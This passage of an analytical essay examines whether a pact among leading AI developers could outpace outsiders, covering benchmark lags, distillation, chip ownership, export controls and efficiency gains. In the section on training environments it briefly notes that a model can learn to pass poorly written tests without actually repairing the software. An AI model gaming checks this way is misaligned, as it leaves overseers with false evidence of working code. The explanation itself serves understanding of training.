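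CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, runs its own set of evaluations. The analysis of 17 benchmarks more directly measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made many of the judgements about which comparisons to accept, though the writers overruled some of them. The table also includes a joint American and British assessment that an expert described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM and Kimi are families of open models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.

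| Models that follow | Period or release | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 on average |
| Best open-weight models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 on average |
| Chinese models, open or closed (Epoch AI) | To about the end of 2025 | Many benchmarks | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
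| Open-weight models (AISI) | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (AISI) | June 2026 | Hacking | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on networks |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | June 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 (Council on Foreign Relations) | Mid-2026 | Hacking | About 6 |
| GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Open-weight models (*How far behind are open models*) | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
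| Open-weight models (*How far behind are open models*) | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

AISI's two results suggest that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and June 2026. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so it is weak evidence that the lag has grown again. All the recent figures are well under a year.

The copies are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI spent $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 on the hacking tasks that both models could solve every time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. A cartel of leading developers could perhaps charge a high price for its newest model for half a year, but it would struggle to keep prices high for older models.

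A U.S. company with a closed model could also be an outsider. In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, that scored about the same on Epoch's index as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. If Meta stayed out of a pact, the members' lead over it would be much smaller than the averages for open models imply.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model, GLM-5.2. Besides the results from AISI and CAISI, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, because it scored about as well as GPT-5.4 on an index published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The estimates differ partly because the lag varies by skill, but there are also reasons to think the shorter estimates are too low.

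The lag on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, is eight to ten months, almost twice the lag on public ones. Developers may train on the questions of well-known tests by accident, or choose whatever training raises the published score. Part of the difference could instead come from faulty testing. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often send them to an independent hosting company rather than the Chinese developer, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. The same analysis suggests that the gap in real work is probably larger still, since big closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them.

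The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model's score must be higher, not just possibly higher given the noise. A similar effect may explain part of the difference between the average lag for open-weight models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models, although the comparisons also cover different models and periods.

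Leading developers sometimes hold back their best finished models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch can't include these because it needs enough public scores. OpenAI, for example, released o3 four months after announcing it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for such delays, because Chinese developers appear to release their models sooner after finishing them.

The lags in the table are all backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level, which is a forecast. A sudden jump at the frontier can lengthen that time without changing the backward-looking lag. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5,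 scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an outsider would need to get from 51 to 60. AISI gives a similar warning about the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Some errors lengthen the measured lag instead. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not look for special ways to improve their performance. OpenAI had access to some questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this could have made closed models look better than they were. On balance, six to ten months is a more reasonable estimate of the lag for outsiders such as Z.ai and Moonshot than the three or four months in the best-known averages.

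### Public knowledge, compute and private technique

Lags are consistent with more than one explanation. Followers might be behind because they don't know the leaders' methods, or because they know them and lack the compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they took its score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

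log[y / (1 − y)] = constant + b × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it represents progress shared across the field. The developer term represents what one firm does better than others with the same compute, for instance because it has better data or more skilful engineers. The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to a single model. According to the paper's estimates, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. This makes it possible to express every other advantage as the extra compute that would have had the same effect.

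Progress shared across developers between the first and last parts of the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Differences between developers were sometimes larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute, and Microsoft, mostly with small models, got about 60 times as much. But the compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the same period, a much larger factor than any of these. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

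Away from the frontier, public and private technique mattered much more, and about equally. So published methods help outsiders match older models, often with far less compute than the originals took, but they are only a small part of what makes the newest model the best. This is good evidence for the counterargument to premise 2.

The study's data end two months after R1, so it mostly describes the time before reasoning models. It estimates compute from parameters and tokens, the usual rule of thumb, which may leave out much of the reinforcement learning that developers now do. It also counts help from another model as part of a developer's private technique, so it may overstate how much of that technique is the developer's own.

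Even among models from the same developer and period, one near the top of the range got 41 times as much from its compute as one near the bottom. Some of these models were specialised for other tasks, so they would naturally do worse on a general test. Still, if a firm gets such uneven results with its own methods, an outsider that has read about them can't count on matching the firm's best.

### Distillation and other ways of following

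A follower can also learn from the leaders' finished models without knowing how those models were made. To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, collects its responses, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the developer can concentrate on a particular skill by choosing the tasks. The strong model may have acquired that skill through long and expensive trial and error, but the follower's model only has to imitate the successful attempts.

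Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some sell tools that let customers do it. DeepSeek distilled R1 by training a series of smaller models, originally from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. Epoch AI compares the smaller models' scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use (billions) | AIME | GPQA |
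|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest in the comparison | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored only 47% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, but 72.6% with R1 as its teacher. Smaller students scored much lower. The two larger students in the table trailed R1 by more on the science questions than on the competition problems, and the reverse was true of the two smaller ones.

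Rivals can also distil each other's models, although this usually breaks the terms of service. Toner (2026) told the US Senate about a report in which Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes about 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. By September 2026 Anthropic was claiming that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic is an interested party because it wants the US government to act against this practice. But Reuters also found that the practice is widespread after reviewing over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models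 to train home-grown rivals*.

It is harder to tell how much distillation helps. Anson Ho of Epoch calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. He guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but he calls the evidence patchy. He cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so a factor of six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Ho doubts that the saving makes up for a tenfold difference in compute. Followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning if they want a model that can reason about many kinds of task.

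ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for all the advantages of being just behind, after the way cyclists save energy by riding in another's slipstream. Followers can skip experiments that the leaders have already shown to fail. They can buy collections of training tasks a few months late for much less. They also learn from researchers who change jobs, talk at parties and publish blog posts, and spies may steal unpublished work.

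Sometimes outsiders can reproduce a frontier system just from knowing that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. A frontier lab's success can also influence what other developers choose to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be making self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

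Leaders also benefit from some of this, because they read the followers' papers and can study their open models. An algorithm such as DeepSeek's soon helps everyone, so Ho doubts that the spread of ideas narrows the gap by much. Distillation is different because training on a model's outputs improves a weaker model much more than a stronger one.

Distillation can take a developer only so far. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. According to another, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. If he is right, firms that rely on distillation threaten a price cartel but pose little threat to a pacing agreement.

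### How far behind the followers would be on their own

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without the total effect of following the Americans.

The calculation relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP starts from the compute available to leading developers, of which the Americans have about 16 times as much as the Chinese, even counting chips the Chinese rent abroad. IFP converts this advantage into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation closes about half of this lead, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to the seven-month gap that Epoch measured to get its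 figure.

Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if every doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds about three and a quarter months. Distillation recovers two of the four doublings, which makes it equivalent to four times the compute and agrees with Ho's guess of "several-fold". If the Americans had only ten times as much compute, the same method would give them a lead of 11 months.

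The estimate of how much distillation contributes is the weakest step. DeepSeek's experiments trained small student models on its own model, with all of the teacher's reasoning visible. A rival trying to learn from Claude has to train a larger model with less material. But ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since IFP's figure leaves out cheap training tasks, leaks and other benefits of following. If two months are added for unreleased models, the Chinese developers are about nine months behind, and without the benefits of following they would be at least 15.5 months behind. Saif Khan, a researcher at another Washington institute, has also estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation.

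Events in late 2026 offer a partial test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI hid more of their models' reasoning and looked harder for suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. The developers have also taken some joint steps against distillation. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the gap should grow over the following months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. But the American government had also made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result, so a wider gap would not be enough to tell which measure had caused it.

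The defences may not last either. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, the customer has to be able to see the code and many of the model's actions, so followers can copy those and use automatic tests to keep the ones that work.

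### What happens when leaders stop or hold models back

Suppose the leading developers are six months ahead and all of them stop improving their models. Outsiders who keep advancing at the frontier's ordinary pace would catch up in six months and then overtake them. At half that pace, catching up would take twelve months. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if American developers slowed down by more than their lead. He was assuming that those projects would advance at something like the full pace.

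ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that if the leaders stopped, outsiders would advance at closer to half the usual pace than the full pace. If outsiders are 6.5 months behind but would be 13.5 months behind on their own, copying might let them catch up quite soon while the leaders stand still. To overtake, however, they would need enough compute and original research to be ahead without help. They would reach that level in 13.5 months if those resources kept growing at the usual rate. Covering 6.5 months of progress in that time means averaging 0.48 of the usual pace. If the leaders slowed to half pace instead of stopping, outsiders moving steadily at full pace would overtake them after 13 months, but outsiders relying on their own resources would need 27.

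This is a simple model and could be wrong in either direction. Outsiders might learn to do original work faster once they had to, or attract researchers who were tired of waiting. They might also have too few chips to keep up even the pace in the model. The model also doesn't apply to an outsider like Meta, which has large resources and less need to copy.

Leaders could instead keep developing at full speed and wait longer before releasing each model. The delay would slow outsiders too, because they can't distil a model they can't use. The following table applies ChinaTalk's figures, assuming that copying always brings outsiders to within 6.5 months of the newest released model and that they never fall more than 13.5 months behind the leaders' best unreleased one.

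| Extra delay before release (months) | Outsiders' lag behind the leaders' best model | Outsiders' lag behind the leaders' newest released model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

For the first seven months, delay lengthens the leaders' real lead without reducing their market advantage. After that, the outsiders are relying on their own resources, so further delay can't slow them down. Their products start to catch up with the ones the leaders are selling, and match them at thirteen and a half months.

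In practice the benefit would be smaller, because even before a release, rivals can learn from leaks, stolen files and researchers who change jobs. ChinaTalk counts all three as ways of following the leaders. The leaders would also lose some income from selling older models, though ChinaTalk thinks their Chinese rivals wouldn't necessarily gain it.

A delay also has to cover every developer whose model is worth copying. If three firms hold back their best models and a fourth releases an equally good one, outsiders can distil that one instead and lose very little. The fourth firm would also win customers from the other three while they waited.

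## Compute as a barrier to outsiders

An outsider that knows how to train a frontier model still needs the chips to do it, and several times as many each year. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and would reach about 3,000 times its present level by 2030 if that growth continued. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) put the cost of training at about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

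Developers also need chips to try out ideas and to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025. It converts their different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

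| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

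The largest data-centre sites now hold more computing power than a leading developer's entire fleet did a year or two ago. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while OpenAI had fewer than 400,000 in total a year earlier. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the first Colossus, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, a price few outsiders could afford. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the biggest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

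### Who owns the chips

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is roughly a million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic alone used. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

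The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, under 40% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. A pact among the five would therefore leave out most of the world's AI compute. The remaining 10 million or so H100-equivalents would be enough for eight more developers the size of Anthropic. Most of that compute is already used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models, and an outsider would have to outbid the present users.

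Open-weight models are a serious problem for a price cartel. Any cloud company with spare chips can run one and sell access to it, so the model's developer doesn't need many chips of its own. Matching the newest frontier model is harder because one developer has to gather enough chips to train it.

### The supply chain

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A factory uses these machines to build up the circuits in layers, following a design that usually comes from another company. The finished processor, called an accelerator, also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Data-centre owners then install the accelerators by the thousand and connect them to a power supply.

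| Step | Main suppliers | How many |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 1 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 3, with TSMC well ahead |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 5 large ones |
| Data centres | The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and others | 5 with most of the capacity, and many smaller ones |
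| Electricity | Utilities and owners of power plants | Many |

The steps in the chip supply chain with the fewest suppliers are the furthest from the AI developers. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. Electricity supply limits how fast anyone can build data centers, but a pact of American developers couldn't use it to hold back Chinese developers, who have plenty of cheap energy.

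Cutting off an outsider's supply of new chips would soon hurt it, even though it would keep the chips it already has. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so an outsider that received no new chips that year would have seen its share fall by about two-thirds.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Anyone willing to wait needs far fewer chips to get the same result. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise the subjects of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Part of the saving comes from hardware, as the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The rest comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency, as better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given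 result. Estimates of these gains range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the lowest of the main estimates. It finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed standard halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a little under a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

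Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then fitted the equation

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

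exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. One of Meta's three model families implies a fourfold improvement a year and another implies twentyfold, while the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the paper tracks the smallest amount of compute that anyone had needed to reach each of several capability levels. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and a few were based on only two or three models.

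These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI estimates how quickly followers, helped by distillation and the other advantages of following, can reach a level that someone has already reached. The other two estimates are closer to measuring how much a developer at the frontier would gain from better methods, which is why Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models. The threefold estimate also misses later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which have become much more important since 2023.

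Training aimed at benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, as a critic objected in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress, and predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold within a year. The post's author thought that quite likely.

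The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed to reach a low score on one test fell 50-fold among major developers over roughly two years, and 8,000-fold if they include small developers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and offers a guess of about a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

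All these rates may overstate the benefit to a small outsider. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 came from switching to the transformer and better balancing model size with the amount of data, two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, which is a bold extrapolation because the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸. If it is even roughly right, a developer with more chips will gain far more from the same published methods than one with fewer.

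### Why the largest spenders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that more developers can reach a given level of capability because it costs less. The *performance effect* is that developers can reach a higher level on the same budget, including those who already spend the most.

Suppose a leader spends ten times as much on training as an outsider, and neither changes its budget. Hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and methods improve tenfold, so a dollar buys 13 times as much effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) each year. If the leader starts with 1,000 units and the outsider with 100, a year later the leader has 13,000 and the outsider 1,300. The outsider has passed the leader's old level, but the leader still has ten times as much compute. Because capability rises roughly with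 the logarithm of compute, the gap in capability stays about the same, even though the absolute gap in compute has grown from 900 units to 11,700.

The time an outsider needs to reach the leader's present level is

log(ratio of budgets) / log(1.3 × yearly gain in efficiency)

years. The following table gives the result in months, assuming fixed budgets and equal access to better methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Outsider with a tenth of the leader's budget | Outsider with a hundredth |
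|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 | 41 |
| 6-fold | 13 | 27 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 22 |
| 16-fold | 9 | 18 |
| 60-fold | 6 | 13 |

An outsider with a tenth of the budget therefore lags by about 9 to 13 months at the mid-range rates, close to the lags measured for the best Chinese developers. The lag would be shorter if the outsider increased its own spending.

How long a pact holds against outsiders depends on what it limits. If members agree not to exceed today's capability, they give up the performance effect while outsiders keep the access effect, and the table shows how soon outsiders catch up. If members only cap the compute in each training run at today's level, they can still benefit from better methods, and an outsider with the same methods has to obtain as much compute as they use. An outsider starting with a tenth of that compute would need just over two years if it tripled its compute every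 year and more than three if it doubled it. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold for longer, but it would also slow progress less.

Leaders can also lose their advantage without any pact if better models stop being more useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly matter. A price cartel would lose its advantage this way with customers who only want their emails summarised, but less so with securities traders, who may pay a lot for a model only slightly better than their competitors'.

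Compute might also help leaders find better methods, since AI models now do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how this could lead to progress that keeps accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over more kinds of research task, and each chip would have to do more research on the tasks already automated. In the paper's simulations, both improve fast enough to sustain the acceleration 49% of the time. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined.

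Tadepalli doesn't model competing developers. But if two developers had the same methods and unequal numbers of chips, the one with more chips could run more automated researchers, and this kind of acceleration would widen its lead. In its review, Epoch AI is more doubtful that progress would accelerate so much, because many efficiency gains may depend on larger training runs. That dependence would also favour the developer with more chips.

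### Who could shut outsiders out

Most AI developers have little power to deny anyone chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Google and Amazon. Google comes closest to controlling its own supply, since it designs accelerators and owns more compute than anyone else, but it still depends on outside factories and memory makers.

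Even developers that own chips have been renting them to rivals. Google supplies Anthropic, and SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. An owner that refused to rent to an outsider would bear the whole loss of rental income, while every member of the pact would share the benefit of excluding that outsider. The other members would have to compensate the owner, and the payments would give the members another thing to argue about.

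Suppliers have even less reason to help. A chip designer that sold to only four AI developers would have to accept whatever terms the four offered, so it prefers many customers. To win its cooperation, the pact would have to pay it more than the outsiders would have, and do the same for every other company that sells a usable chip. At the lithography stage, the pact would have to pay only ASML, but ASML sells machines to chip factories, and one factory may supply both members and outsiders.

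Leading developers could still crowd outsiders out by buying more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. By May 2026, the price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% that year. Buying this much compute wouldn't require any agreement to exclude others, but it would be extremely expensive, and high prices would encourage suppliers to expand.

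Governments are better placed than developers to keep chips from outsiders, because they can forbid a sale that both buyer and seller want. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and he wants staying out to become less and less attractive. That would give the coalition a way to punish outsiders, which a pact among developers lacks.

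Export controls apply to countries, so they wouldn't stop an American company that stayed out of a pacing agreement from buying as many chips as it could afford. If the controls work, Premise 3, that members can't exclude or punish outsiders, is false for Chinese outsiders but still true for Meta or a well-funded start-up in California. To exclude American outsiders, the government would have to license the use of chips at home or make the pact's terms binding on everyone.

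### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the US tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. Chinese developers' access to chips therefore depends a good deal on American policy, and a change in that policy could weaken a pact that relied on the controls.

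Some chips reach China illegally. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The essay also cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips it could not legally buy. One highly uncertain estimate puts the number of Nvidia chips smuggled in 2024 at over 100,000. That many chips would matter greatly to a single developer, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close much of the gap between China and the United States.

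Renting chips has been an easier way around the export controls. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres that contain restricted American chips. When Anthropic published its essay in May 2026, American law covered sales of chips but not their use over the internet. The government made renting harder later that year.

China also makes its own accelerators. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, but this is partly because Nvidia stopped exporting. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could grow even as this ratio falls, if Nvidia's grows faster. Chinese factories have no EUV lithography machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale.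 They do have older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on the sale and servicing of those too.

Chip controls also give China a stronger reason to develop substitutes, much as a cartel's high prices encourage new producers. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls and that there is little evidence it will catch up. That view is reasonable for the next two or three years but less certain for the next ten.

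### Could the controls secure a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic's essay describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped smuggling, offshore renting and large-scale distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has left these routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI and make it easier to engage with China on safety.

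Anthropic would benefit commercially from the measures it recommends, because they would weaken competitors that sell cheaper models and leave fewer buyers for chips that Anthropic needs. That is a reason to check the forecast against other evidence, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Ho and colleagues' equation allows a rough check. They find that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, so if two developers differ only in compute, the lead of the larger one is

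12 × k × log(ratio of compute) / 0.55

months. The table applies this to three estimates of the American advantage, assuming that training runs differ by the same factor as total compute. The 11-fold figure comes from a study that Anthropic cites, which assumes stricter controls. The 16-fold one is the Institute for Progress's estimate for leading developers. The 50-fold one shows what would happen if the whole gap were as wide as the one between Nvidia's and Huawei's planned output in 2027.

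| American advantage in compute | Lead in months, k = 0.168 | Lead in months, k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 11-fold | 9 | 10 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 12 |
| 50-fold | 14 | 17 |

By this method, a 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of about 700 times with the average value of k, or nearly 250 times with the higher one. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the controls become much more effective, but compute alone is unlikely to produce the upper end. For that, American developers would also need better private methods, or AI that speeds up their own research more than their rivals'.

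The check doesn't count distillation, which shortens the lead in practice. It also assumes American developers keep advancing at full speed. If they slowed under a pacing agreement, tight chip controls would limit how quickly Chinese developers could close the gap.

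## Data, unpublished know-how and unreleased models

Two developers with the same number of chips and access to the same published papers can still build very different models, because each has private data and know-how. A closed group of leading developers could use these against outsiders without help from chip makers or governments, but it would gain little from secrets that soon leak or lose their value.

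### What a paper leaves out

A developer may report in a paper that a model learned from 15 trillion tokens of text without disclosing which text. Developers start with a copy of much of the public web, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. They add licensed archives, examples that they pay people to write, and text that other models generate. A rival can download the same web pages but can't see the filters or the proportions. It has to train many small models on different mixtures to find filters and proportions that work well.

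For reinforcement learning, a developer also needs training environments. Each consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a way to grade the result. A programming environment might contain broken software, a simulated computer to work on, and tests that the repaired program must pass. If the tests are poorly written, the model can learn to pass them without repairing anything. A paper can explain the idea in a paragraph, but building thousands of environments and closing their loopholes takes a lot of work.

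Customers supply another kind of data when they reject an answer, rewrite code the model suggested or give up on a task. These records show where the model fails at real work, and a developer with few customers has no equivalent.

Failed experiments are valuable too, and researchers seldom publish them. A hypothetical training recipe with six choices and three plausible options for each has 729 possible combinations. A rival that learns the right option for three of the choices has only 27 left to consider. Someone who has worked on the recipe could tell the rival those three options in a short conversation.

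Large-scale engineering has become easier to copy, partly because chip designers want people to use their chips. Nvidia, for example, published Megatron, a program for training one large model across many chips. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* cites a graduate student who had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 and thought that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron and enough money. Meta and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs later used a newer version of Megatron to build models about as large as GPT-3.

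Access to a developer's code saves less time for teams that could have written it themselves. By one estimate, if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3 in advance, the volunteer group EleutherAI would have finished its smaller model about two months sooner (90% range of one to six months). Meta, which had more staff with more experience, would have saved about two weeks (one to six weeks). Withholding code therefore does least to slow well-staffed outsiders, which pose the greatest threat to a pact.

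### Developers publish less than they used to

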